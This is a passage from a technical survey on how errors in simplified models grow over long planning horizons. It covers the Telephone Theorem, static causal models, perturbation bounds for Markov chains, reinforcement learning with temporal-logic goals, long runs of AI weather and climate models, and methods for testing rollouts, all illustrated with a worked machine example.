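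Applying the method to the machine with a fixed load gives a very different abstraction from the owner's. Under heavy load, the influence of the current condition is multiplied by 0.96 at each step and is below 2 per cent after 100 steps. Under light load, the current condition lasts forever. For large m, the method therefore gives three macro-states: light load and working, light load and stopped, and heavy load. The load, which the owner's model discards, matters most for the distant future.

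Wentworth concludes more generally that when information passes through a long chain of steps, whatever the steps do not preserve almost perfectly is eventually lost. He calls this the Telephone Theorem. He argues that perfect preservation requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of the state at one step always equals some function of the state at the next. In a box of gas, the motions of individual molecules soon become unpredictable, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. This would explain why physicists describe a gas with a few such quantities.

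Suppose the machine has a heavy load and is equally likely to start out working or stopped. Its condition after 10 steps contains about 0.35 bits of information about its starting condition, out of a possible 1 bit. After 100 steps, it contains about 0.0002 bits. By contrast, if the load was random at the start, observing it at any later time gives us the full bit about its original value.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states the argument for finite Markov chains. Its central lemma concerns three successive variables, M₀, M₁ and M₂. M₁ and M₂ carry equal information about M₀ exactly when, for every pair of values they can take together, conditioning on either value gives the same probabilities for M₀. Information about the initial state never increases along the chain, so it must level off, and the chain then preserves these probabilities.

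Critics have called the result close to a tautology, because it amounts to the fact that a quantity that can only fall, but not below zero, must eventually settle. The theorem also gives no practical method for finding the preserved quantities in a complicated system. And it describes an infinite limit, while planners have finite horizons. Wentworth accepts this last criticism and has said that extending the work to finite cases was harder than he expected. For a planner with a horizon of 100 steps, a quantity that fades over 1,000 steps matters as much as a conserved one, even though it vanishes in the theorem's infinite limit.

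Another objection is that the theorem covers only what later variables reveal about one fixed starting variable, so it does not show that a small summary of the present is enough to predict many different things in the distant future. The preserved quantities also need not be few or simple, and Wentworth has conceded that he was too quick to assume they would be.

Many unreliable copies can also preserve information together. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, and repeats the process with each copy. Every cut adds a random error, so no single string preserves the length. But the average length of all the strings changes less and less with each round, and in the limit its error is no larger than that of a single cut. An abstraction that kept only one string would lose information that the average retains.

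Even a perfectly conserved quantity may be a poor basis for a model on its own. The machine's load never changes, but a lightly loaded machine may or may not be working. To run a model forward, a planner needs variables that together predict their own next values, which is what lumpability requires.

### Static models as compressed dynamics

Many causal models have no time steps. They relate variables such as price and demand, or dose and blood pressure, by equations that are supposed to hold once the system has settled. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, proposes that a static structural causal model is "a compression protocol" for a dynamical one, discarding information about time but keeping the equilibria and how interventions shift them.

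Suppose Y at each step is 0.9 times its previous value plus the previous value of X. Permanently raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 after one step, about 6.5 after ten and eventually 10. Beretta proves that, for stable linear systems like this one, adding up the coefficients for all the time lags gives a static model with the correct long-run effects. Here it is Y = 0.9Y + X, or Y = 10X. This model gives an effect of 10 even if the planner needs to know the effect after only a few steps.

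A static model may therefore be very wrong at first and become accurate as the system settles, whereas the machine's high-level model is exact at the first step and gets worse. Using a static model once per step is reasonable only if the system settles within each step. A model of Y in which each step covers 100 original steps would meet this condition, because less than 0.01 per cent of the adjustment remains by then.

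Beretta's theorem relates the static model to averages over long periods, so it avoids the problem that Janzing and colleagues found with variables recorded at the same moment.

The path to equilibrium may matter more than the equilibrium. Beretta gives the example of a government that fixes the number of births per year. The population's age structure would settle after about 110 years, but policymakers would care about the workforce and the cost of pensions in the meantime. In a simple model of predators and prey, the two populations rise and fall in cycles, so the equilibrium is a poor guide to their sizes in any given year. In both cases, a planner who cares about the trajectory would lose the relevant information by looking only at the equilibrium.

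Static models also need the system to settle in the same way wherever it starts. Beretta's general result for systems with noise guarantees this under conditions that, in the simplest case, amount to contraction, meaning that each step must bring any two states closer together. A conserved quantity breaks this condition, because states with different values of that quantity can never converge.

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, found the same problem in a basic chemical reaction. An enzyme binds to a substrate to form a complex, which then breaks up into a product and the free enzyme. New substrate flows in constantly. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. With the reaction rates they used in their simulations, the substrate settles at a concentration of 0.8 if the total is 1, but at about 0.31 if it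 is 2.

The static model's equations allow both outcomes and don't determine which one occurs. Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of the four equilibrium concentrations alone can fully represent how the reaction settles and how this depends on its starting state. They propose a more general type of model that can include the conserved total as an extra constraint and specify the interventions under which it holds.

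Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, argues that equilibrium can also erase the direction of causation. While a gas is adjusting to a change, one variable drives another. Once it has settled, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, but we can't tell from it which of them responded. To predict an intervention's effect, we have to specify which variable we set, which one responds and what we hold fixed. Kalinin treats an ordinary static causal model as the special case in which the system has a single isolated equilibrium, whereas a gas has a range of them.

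An intervention can even stop a system from settling at the equilibrium that the static model describes. Beretta gives the example of a pendulum balanced upright on a cart, which moves to correct the pendulum whenever it starts to fall, so the whole system is stable. In his simplified model, if someone holds the cart still, the pendulum's deviation grows by a factor of about 1.41 per step, or 32 over ten steps. The static equations may still have a solution for a stationary cart, but the pendulum will not stay at that solution.

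## Comparing end-state values with trajectory values

The machine's owner may want to know whether it will be working on the last day, or how often it will have stopped by then. The high-level model has the same one-step error of 0.01 for both questions, yet one prediction can be almost exact while the other is badly wrong. The difference depends mainly on whether the effect of the system's earlier states fades over time.

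### The path is at least as hard to predict as the end

Every event about the end state, such as "working at step 100", is also an event about the whole trajectory. But many trajectory events, such as "stopped exactly twice", can't be read from the end state. Total variation distance is the largest difference over all events, so it can't be smaller for paths than for end states:

end-state distance ≤ path distance.

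Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove how large the path distance can become. They study Markov chains whose states carry labels, and an observer sees only the labels, just as a planner sees only macro-states. Two states match within ε if they have the same label and, whatever set of states one of them may enter next, the other enters matching states with a probability at most ε lower. From two such states,

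path distance after T steps ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

This is the same limit as the saturating bound on the end state. Both follow from the overlap argument, because each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap between whole histories and of the overlap between current states.

The bound applies to any property that depends only on the first T steps. In one test, Bian and Abate model a resort where rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely but also lowers the humidity, which makes later rain less likely. Their abstraction divides humidity into 1,000 bands. It gives a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, and they bound the error at 0.003. The exact probability is 0.365845, so the actual error is about 0.0004.

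No smaller limit works for all processes. In Bian and Abate's worst case, as with the earlier machine that stops for good in the model but never in reality, one process can enter a permanent goal state that the other never reaches. You can then tell from the end state whether the process ever reached the goal, so the end-state distance is as large as the path distance, and a planner gains nothing by caring only about the end. The two distances can differ only if the end state has lost information about the path, which happens when the influence of earlier states fades.

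The one-step error can also overstate the path distance. Bian and Abate describe two processes that produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities, but one makes its random choice a step earlier. Similarly, a lottery's public record is the same whether it draws the winning number in secret on Monday or in public on Wednesday. The two starting states don't match within any ε below 0.5, yet their path distance is zero.

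Grouping similar states can have the opposite effect and hide a large one-step error. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a row of states in which each matches its neighbour within a small ε, but the first never moves to a particular outcome and the last always does. With 101 states, the probability of moving to that outcome need differ by only 0.01 between neighbours. A modeller who groups states because each resembles the next would put the first and last in one macro-state, and no single prediction could be close to the truth for both.

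### The machine after 100 and 300 steps

In the original example, the machine gets a new load at every step. Its true switching probability is 0.01, but the model uses 0.02. If the machine starts out working, the true probability that it is working at step T is ½ + ½ × 0.98ᵀ, while the model gives ½ + ½ × 0.96ᵀ. The true probability that it has never stopped is 0.99ᵀ, while the model gives 0.98ᵀ.

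| Quantity | Truth, 100 steps | Model, 100 steps | Truth, 300 steps | Model, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of working at the end | 0.566 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| Probability of never having stopped | 0.366 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Expected share of steps spent working | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Expected number of switches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Probability of at most four switches | 0.997 | 0.949 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

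The error in the model's probability that the machine is working at the end rises to 0.127 at step 34 and then shrinks. At first, the model's extra switches make its probability too low. Later, the machine has had so many chances to switch that its starting condition hardly matters, and the model's probability and the true one both approach one half.

They approach the same number only because the model's stopping and restarting probabilities are wrong by the same factor. If another model used 0.02 for stopping but the correct 0.01 for restarting, its one-step error would still be 0.01, but in the long run it would predict that the machine works a third of the time instead of half. That error would remain even though forgetting stops it from growing.

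The error in the probability of never having stopped peaks at 0.25 at step 69. It then shrinks for a different reason: a stop becomes almost certain in both cases.

The error in total working time grows during the early steps and levels off at 12.5 steps, because later steps add almost nothing to it. The error therefore shrinks as a share of the run's length as the run gets longer. If each working step earns 5 and each stopped step loses 2, the error in expected earnings never exceeds 87.5.

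The error in the expected number of switches keeps growing by 0.01 per step, regardless of the machine's condition, so it reaches 1 after 100 steps and 3 after 300. If every switch wears out a part, the model will always predict twice as much wear as it should.

The next table compares the end-state distance with the path distance and the worst-case bound.

| Steps | End-state distance | Path distance | Bound on both |
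|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.82 | 0.99996 |

The probability of a path depends only on how many times the machine switches, so the path distance can be computed from an event about the number of switches. After 300 steps, that event is "at most four switches", which has probability 0.82 under one model and 0.28 under the other.

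Bian and Abate interpret these distances with a guessing game like that of Rischel and Weichwald. An observer guesses whether a record comes from the real machine or the model, and the best possible chance of being right is one half plus half the distance. After 300 steps, an observer who sees the whole record can be right 77 per cent of the time, while one who sees only the last condition can be right barely more than half the time.

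A model can have a small end-state error and still be a poor guide for planning. At step 300, the model correctly gives a probability of about 0.5 that the machine is working, but it would give almost the same probability if the machine had started out stopped. Suppose the owner is deciding whether to repair a stopped machine at the start. The repair actually raises the probability of working at step 300 by only 0.002, and the model predicts practically no increase. Over all 300 steps, however, the repair adds 49 working steps and the model predicts only 24, so an owner who used the model to judge running time would undervalue the repair by about half.

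### Bounds for systems that forget

The saturating bound rises towards 1 even for the machine's end state, where the error fades. A better bound uses how quickly the system's starting state stops mattering. Let K be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two starting states. If K is below 1, two copies of the process started in different states become harder to tell apart with every step.

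Mitrophanov (2005), in *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*, uses this number, called the ergodicity coefficient, to bound how far an approximate chain can drift from the true one. If the two chains have the same starting distribution,

error at step T ≤ ε × (1 + K + K² + ... + Kᵀ⁻¹) ≤ ε / (1 − K).

This has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, with distances now measured in probability. (Mitrophanov's norm is twice the total variation distance, but that factor cancels when both sides use the same norm.)

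For the real machine, K is 0.98, the distance between the next-step distributions of a working machine, which is working at the next step with probability 0.99, and a stopped one, which is working at the next step with probability 0.01. The bound is 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5 at every horizon. In the model, K is 0.96, which gives a bound of 0.25. The largest actual error is 0.127.

*Perturbations of Markov Chains* (Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz, 2024) points out that the real process and the model are interchangeable in the theorem, so a planner can use whichever K is smaller. This is convenient because the modeller always knows the model's K but may not know the real system's. The bound on the one-step error must still hold for every state.

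Rudolf and colleagues also give a version for two chains that start from different distributions:

error at step T ≤ Kᵀ × initial error + ε × min(T, 1/(1 − K)).

In their proof, the two chains run side by side, with the random draws chosen to keep their states as close as possible. The result also holds for Wasserstein distance. If the owner enters the wrong starting condition into the machine's model, the initial error is 1, but that error contributes less than 0.02 to the bound after 100 steps.

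In this bound, 1/(1 − K) is roughly the number of steps over which a past state still affects the current one, which is 25 for the machine's model. Once the horizon is longer than this, the bound depends on that number rather than on the horizon, so the same model can be as reliable for the end state after 10,000 steps as after 100.

Measuring over a single step can make a system seem to forget its starting state more slowly than it does. Mitrophanov uses a three-state model of an ion channel, a protein pore in a cell membrane. The two outer states connect only through the middle one, so two copies that start at opposite ends are very unlikely to be in the same state after one step. K is therefore about 0.999, and a one-step error of 0.0003 gives a bound of 0.30. Over 50 steps, the copies have more time to reach the same state, so using K for a 50-step block lowers the bound to about 0.04,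 even after multiplying the one-step error by 50. Blocks of 300 steps give a worse bound of about 0.09, because the extra forgetting no longer makes up for the larger multiplier.

In general, the one-step error should be much smaller than one divided by the system's memory. In *Second-order perturbation bounds for Gibbs samplers under strong spatial mixing*, Lin, Smith and Zhao (2026) confirm that some Markov chains need this much accuracy. But they prove that for certain chains that change only a small part of a large system at each step, an error of about one divided by the square root of the memory can be small enough. With a memory of 10,000 steps, this would relax the requirement from well below 0.0001 to roughly 0.01. Their result concerns the long-run distribution of states, so it does not give the same improvement for whole paths.

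### How memory variables undo forgetting

Adding a memory variable can turn a trajectory value into an end-state value, but the bound for forgetting systems must then use K for the enlarged state. Adding a flag for "ever stopped" raises the model's K from 0.96 to 0.98, which doubles the bound to 0.5. K rises because two copies of the model, one with the flag set and one without, can't match until the second has stopped too. If the machine could never stop, the copies would never match, so K would be 1 and the bound would have no limit.

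Once the flag is set, it stays set, like a conserved quantity. The machine's error in "never stopped" still fades because the flag almost certainly ends up set in both the real system and the model. In a process with two permanent outcomes, such as success and failure, the error may not fade, because if the model sends too many runs to the wrong outcome, no later step corrects it.

A counter removes forgetting more completely. A copy that starts with a count of 50 stays ahead, on average, of one that starts at zero, however long the two run. They can't reach the same state in one step, so K is 1. With a switch counter in the machine's state, the end-state distance after 300 steps is 0.53, exactly the same as the path distance. Adding the counter therefore makes the value easier to compute but doesn't improve accuracy.

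### Questions without a deadline

Unlike "Will the machine stop within 100 steps?", the question "Will the machine ever stop?" has no deadline. The bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ doesn't help with such questions because it approaches 1 as T grows.

Spork and colleagues give an example of three states that match within ε, however small ε is, yet reach a goal with probabilities 0, ½ and 1. We can build a similar example from three processes that each end with probability 0.0001 per step. The first always ends in failure, the second in success or failure with equal probability, and the third always in success. Their next-step probabilities differ by at most 0.0001. The first and third differ in their probability of success by 0.01 after 100 steps and by 0.63 after 10,000, and the difference approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

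A question without a deadline can still have a reliable answer if events settle it quickly. Spork and colleagues take the following bound from work by Haesaert and others:

error in the probability of reaching the goal ≤ ε × expected number of steps until the outcome is settled.

The outcome is settled when the process either reaches the goal or enters a state from which the goal is impossible. The theorem requires the labels to identify every such impossible state, so that the matching never pairs one with a state from which the goal is still possible. Spork and colleagues prove that the bound is as tight as possible. In their example, if the outcome takes 100 steps on average to settle and ε is 0.001, the probability of reaching the goal can be 0.5 in one process and 0.4 in the other.

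Suppose the machine is producing a batch. At each step, it finishes the batch with probability 0.05 or stops and ruins it with probability 0.01, but the model uses 0.02 for stopping. The true probability of eventually finishing is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the model's is 5/7, or about 0.71. In the model, the batch is finished or ruined in about 14 steps on average, so the bound is 0.14, close to the actual error of 0.12. The owner can use the model for this question even without a deadline.

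In reinforcement learning, the same sensitivity makes it impossible to guarantee a good plan. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study goals written in linear temporal logic. They prove that a program can learn a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a reasonable number of samples if and only if the goal is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a trajectory satisfies it. The number of samples may depend on the size of the environment and on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on unknown transition probabilities.

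The paper's basic example has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and each otherwise leaves the program where it is. Repeating the first action eventually reaches the goal for certain, while repeating the second never does. The program does not know which action is which, and it can only guess until it observes a move to the goal or the dead end. To fail at most 10 per cent of the time, it needs at least 1,609 samples if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

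Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a nearly optimal policy.

The theorem applies to programs that must work in any environment, so extra knowledge about the environment can change the result. One option is to assume a minimum transition probability. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead uses the recurrence time, which is how long a run must last to visit, with high probability, every state in some inescapable group of states at least twice. By then, the run has almost certainly entered the part of the system where it will remain, so its recent behaviour shows what will keep happening.

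If their algorithm learns every transition probability to within ε/(number of states × recurrence time), its policy is within 6ε of the best one. Here ε is the chosen tolerance, not the one-step error. With 10 states, a recurrence time of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, each probability must be correct to within one millionth. This accuracy gives the planner a guarantee that isn't limited to a fixed time horizon.

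Knowing only the smallest transition probability gives a much weaker guarantee. For the real machine, whose smallest probability is 0.01, the formula of Perez and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 212,000 steps on the recurrence time at a tolerance of 0.01. The actual recurrence time is under 500 steps, because the machine only has to stop once and stay stopped for one more step in most runs.

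### What discounting costs

Perez and colleagues note that small errors in transition probabilities cause only small errors in value if the value has a fixed horizon or a discount. For example, a machine that stops with probability 0.0001 per step scores 0 on the condition "the machine never stops" without a discount, but about 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99. Mistaking it for a machine that can't stop then changes the score by only about 0.01. Alur and colleagues prove that a learning program can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for any temporal-logic goal discounted in this way.

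But discounting also changes the planner's objective. A machine that stops after 1,000 steps scores 0.99996, almost the same as one that never stops. If the owner needs the machine never to stop, discounting replaces that requirement with a preference for stopping late.

Alur and colleagues give a more surprising example, in which a goal requires a condition to hold forever and also to fail at some point. No trajectory can meet both requirements. With discounting, a trajectory's score is the smaller of two numbers, one that rises the longer the condition holds and another that falls. If the discount factor is 0.99, the best plan is to maintain the condition for about 69 steps and then break it, which scores about 0.5.

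Setting a fixed deadline has a drawback too, because it can make different requirements equivalent. In ordinary temporal logic, "p keeps happening again and again" differs from "p eventually becomes true for good". Alur and colleagues explain that when the trajectory is finite, both formulas mean only that p is true at the last step. A planner who cares about the difference has to state a new requirement, such as a minimum number of occurrences before the deadline.

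### When the average survives but the end state does not

A chaotic system can reverse the pattern in the machine example. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles at every step and drops its whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. An initial error of one millionth also doubles at each step, and after about 20 steps the predicted number is useless. But for almost every starting point, the number is above 0.5 about half the time, so a model that starts from a slightly wrong number will still usually estimate that fraction well over 1,000 steps.

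A long-run average can be much easier to predict than the exact state on the last day, even though the path distance is at least as large as the end-state distance. The path distance measures the error on the worst-predicted event about the path, and the end-state distance does the same for events about the end. A long-run average is only one fact about the path, so its error can be much smaller than the path distance.

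Weather and climate are the familiar example. According to *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), forecasts of daily upper-air conditions at individual locations stop being more useful than climatology, the normal statistics for the time of year, after about two to three weeks. Averaging over up to 16 days and over larger areas extends the limit to about three to four weeks. Beyond that, ordinary physics-based forecasts can become substantially worse than climatology, so a planner would do better to use the historical average.

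A simple formula explains how a realistic forecast can be worse than an average. Let s be the size of the forecast's departures from normal, relative to the real ones, and ρ their correlation with the real ones. Relative to the typical error of climatology, the forecast error is

√(1 + s² − 2sρ).

If the forecast still varies realistically but has lost all correlation with reality, then s = 1 and ρ = 0, and the error is √2. Guessing the average would give an error of only 1. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026) uses this comparison to assess a learned ocean model over a 180-day run. The model did not collapse into a smooth average ocean, but its medium-sized currents had too little energy, and its large-scale departures from normal in quantities such as temperature were too strong. A value based on the ocean's variability would therefore be wrong even if the planner did not care about any particular day.

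For a probability forecast, chaos has much the same effect as forgetting in the machine. If small differences in today's weather grow into every kind of weather normal for the season, the correct probabilities two months ahead are close to climatology. A good probabilistic model can match those probabilities, but it can't predict whether it will rain on the chosen day.

Learned models can now run for climate timescales. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, trained a model of the global atmosphere that produces many possible forecasts. From the third day onward, the spread of these forecasts matched their actual error to within 4 per cent. When the researchers ran the model for 1,000 years, with ocean temperatures and other outside conditions repeating each year, the average amount of water in the atmosphere drifted by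 less than 0.2 per cent.

A planner might want more than that stability. The model receives ocean temperatures from outside at every step, so it does not predict the whole climate. Given observed ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide, it followed the warming from 1940 to 2020 with an error of 0.05°C. But it underestimated how much the annual global average varies, and especially missed unusually high years, even though its weather forecasts were well calibrated.

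McGibbon and colleagues found a more serious error when they held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let ocean temperatures change as observed. The model then predicted only about half of the observed warming from 1980 to 2019. They consider this physically implausible, because the warming ocean should still have warmed the land. Apparently the model had learned to use carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting warming. Its average was accurate for the observed history, in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperatures rose together, but not when the intervention separated them. Judging a climate policy requires accuracy under interventions like this one.

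Some trajectory values also depend on more than the average. An earlier version of the model, trained to minimise squared error, smoothed out small areas of intense rain. It kept only 36 per cent of the smallest-scale variation in rainfall, while the new version keeps 86 per cent. The earlier version also underestimated the heaviest rain, while the new one gets the frequency of days with more than 100 millimetres about right. A reservoir manager who needs average rainfall could tolerate this smoothing, but an engineer who needs to know the number of floods could not.

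The error in a count keeps growing even in a stable climate, just as it does for the machine. A version of the new model with a six-hour time step produces 60 tropical cyclones a year, compared with 65.4 in the data McGibbon and colleagues trained it on. The rate is 8 per cent too low however long the run lasts, but the total is 54 storms short after ten years and would be about 540 short after a century.

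Many other learned weather models can't sustain realistic runs. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps for most of them. FourCastNet's extreme values began to grow exponentially after about eight days. GraphCast's near-surface temperatures remained stable for almost a year before their extremes also began to grow exponentially. Pangu's values never grew this way, but its temperatures lost their seasonal cycle after about six months and settled into a state that no longer changed. Only Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM avoided both failures in all the variables in the main comparison.

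In one experiment, Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June. Within days, its predictions moved away from the January weather and began to follow the June cycle. A smaller version without date information remained stable but lost the seasonal cycle. So the date information kept the model's long-run temperatures realistic after the initial weather had ceased to matter. A good seasonal cycle therefore gives a planner no evidence that the model can predict the effect of a change in the initial state.

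Stability may also depend on the starting state. Lehmann and colleagues cite an earlier test in which NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with physics equations, completed stable 40-year runs from only 22 of 37 starting states. In contrast, *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025) found that all the generative models it ran for a simulated century (146,095 steps) remained stable. But those models were imitating a simplified climate model, which is easier than reproducing the real atmosphere.

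Better short-range forecasts do not ensure better long-run averages. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that developers usually train AI weather models to reduce errors over a few days, whereas climate depends on statistics over years or decades. A tiny bias in evaporation may be too small to notice in tomorrow's forecast but gradually dry out the atmosphere, while a large error in a storm's position may ruin a forecast without affecting average rainfall.

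The same warning applies to chaotic systems. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) shows that a neural network can have a small error on test data but still produce the wrong long-run averages and the wrong rate at which nearby states separate. Accuracy improved when training also included the Jacobian, which describes how the next state responds to small changes in the current one. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore have very different long-run averages if only one has learned this response.

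Researchers have begun to compare the long-run behavior of climate models directly. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) gives learned models the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice from 1979 to 2024 and compares the atmospheres they produce. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, a review, reports that several reproduce the main features of the historical atmosphere and its response to El Niño. It considers success on the historical record necessary but not sufficient, and calls for further tests of how models respond to changes such as rising carbon dioxide.

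## Testing the model by running it forward

After 300 steps, the machine's high-level model is almost exact about whether the machine is working, but it predicts twice the true number of switches. We could calculate these errors only because we knew the true switching probability. For a real system, we have to measure them by running the model from real starting states and comparing its predictions with what happened.

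### How to run the test

1. Set aside complete real trajectories at least as long as the planning horizon, and use no part of them to fit the model. If there are no such records but there is a low-level simulator, run the simulator to produce them.
2. Start the model in the first state of each trajectory and apply the same actions at the same steps. After the start, feed the model only its own predictions. If the model is random, repeat each run many times.
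3. At several horizons, such as 1, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps, compute the planner's value from the real trajectory and from the rollouts.
4. Plot the error against the horizon, with separate curves for the end state, running totals and path events such as "ever stopped".

The test trajectories should include the interventions the planner is considering. Replaying recorded actions is enough for an unconditional plan. For a conditional plan, the test should also use the plan to select actions based on the model's predictions. Otherwise, it misses errors that the plan magnifies by responding to them, as a thermostat can.

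Each curve needs a baseline, a trivial prediction that the model should beat. One option is to predict that nothing changes, and another is to predict the long-run average. For the machine at step 300, always predicting a 0.5 chance of working is as accurate as using the model.

The number of starts needed depends on the value. The table shows roughly how many real runs are needed for the error in the machine's model to be twice the standard error, which is the typical chance variation in an average. It assumes enough rollouts to make the model's own noise negligible.

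| Quantity | Real runs, 100 steps | Real runs, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Working at the end | 290 | 740,000 |
| Total working time | 43 | 145 |
| Never stopped | 17 | 86 |
| Number of switches | 4 | 2 |

Detecting the error reliably takes about twice as many runs. Even so, a few machines would reveal the wrong switching rate, while a test of the end state at step 300 would almost certainly miss it.

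A tester may need about 1/d² runs to show that a predicted probability is right to within d. That is 100 runs for a tolerance of 0.1 and 10,000 for 0.01. If an event never happens in 100 real runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Overlapping stretches of one long record provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs, because they share many events.

### Telling bias from noise

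A real run of a random process will usually differ from the model's rollout even if the model is perfect. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives the example of a coin that someone flips once and then leaves alone. If the real coin lands heads and the model's coin lands tails, the two disagree at every later step, even though the model has the right probabilities.

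The same happens with the machine. At step 100, a real run and a rollout from a perfect model differ on the machine's condition with probability 0.491, compared with 0.499 for the flawed model. Comparing runs one by one would hardly distinguish the two models, so the tester should take many real runs and compare the fraction in which the machine is working with the fraction the model predicts.

Averaging over more runs reduces noise but not bias. If quadrupling the number of starts halves the gap, the gap was probably noise. But biases in opposite directions can cancel, as they do across the fleet of robots with slightly large or small wheels. Repeated runs of the same robot would reveal its bias, because its errors always have the same sign.

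Learned models can add their own noise. Many are ensembles, sets of models fitted separately to the same data. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of picking a random member at each step. This adds the members' disagreement to the real randomness of the process, so the rollouts spread too widely, especially at later steps.

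Frauenknecht and colleagues separate the two sources. They estimate the process's randomness from the spread that each member predicts, and the model's error from the differences between the members' average predictions. This requires the ensemble to have negligible bias. If every member were fitted only to the machine's heavy-load records, they would all estimate a switching probability near 0.02, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the model was accurate.

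### What makes rollout errors grow

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, used tests like this to find out why errors compound. They trained neural networks to predict a system's next step, ran them forward under given actions and recorded the squared error at each step. They used separate sets of 100 trajectories for training and testing.

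The main system had three variables and an adjustable number ρ. Disturbances eventually die away if ρ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, much as the Lipschitz constant K would suggest. When ρ was well below 1, the error soon leveled off. The error became much larger as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot.

Other factors had less effect on error growth. Random noise in the system made predictions less accurate but did not make the errors compound faster. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 also made little difference to error growth, as long as the researchers limited how strongly the variables affected one another. In simulated robots, the ranking of model types changed from task to task, so a model's success on one system is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

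Lambert and colleagues found that the error usually levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control, so a model with a flat error curve can still predict badly. On the main system, a linear model and a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks. This is partly because the experiment varied the effect of the actions randomly between trajectories, so no model could learn it. When they removed the actions, the error fell by a factor of about 100.

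### Good single steps and useless rollouts

Talvitie shows that a model can have the lowest possible one-step error for its type and still be useless for planning. In his video game, Shooter, a player fires at targets and earns extra points for hitting a column that contains a moving bullseye. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, one image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't predict the bullseye's next position, but it can predict everything else perfectly.

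This weakness matters during a rollout, even though the player can score without hitting a bullseye. The wrong pixels produce an image that could never occur in the real game. The model was not trained on such images, so it makes further mistakes, and these spread to parts of the game it would normally predict correctly. Soon it assigns a low probability to the targets themselves surviving more than a few steps, which makes it useless for deciding when to shoot.

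Another model of the same type makes the same mistakes on real images but gives reasonable predictions when given an impossible one, so its rollouts remain useful. The ordinary one-step test can't distinguish these two models because it uses only real images. Measuring the worst-case one-step error would cover impossible images too, but testers usually measure the average error on real data.

A similar gap appears in models that generate video. *PAN* (2025) compares two systems built on the same video generator and finds that only one remains stable over long sequences of actions.

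A tester can check whether errors persist by inserting one on purpose. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) adds a false fact to the state of a model that makes predictions in text. The false fact continued to affect later predictions when the model repeatedly used its own predictions as input, but its effect faded in a version that did not feed predicted states back in.

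Choosing between models requires comparing their initial errors as well as how fast those errors grow, because a fast-growing error may start much smaller. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of world model, which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions. Each received 10 real steps and then predicted 90 more. MoSim, which is based on differential equations, had a low error at first, but the error grew exponentially with the horizon. The other three models' errors grew more slowly.

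Yet over the 90 steps, MoSim still had the lowest average error on three of the four physics tasks for which Li and colleagues give detailed results. On a spinning object, its squared error was 0.63, compared with 2.3 for the next best model. On the video game Pong, it had the highest error of the four models. A planner should therefore compare the error curves at the planning horizon. Error can also fall with time, as it did on the spinning task, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

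### When long rollouts work

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 reported very different limits on how long a rollout stays useful. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that one type of model differed substantially from real robot trajectories at step 50. By step 100, its predictions were badly corrupted in all three examples from a set of long tasks. The paper's own model, trained differently, stayed closer to reality, and longer rollouts from it produced better robot policies within the range tested.

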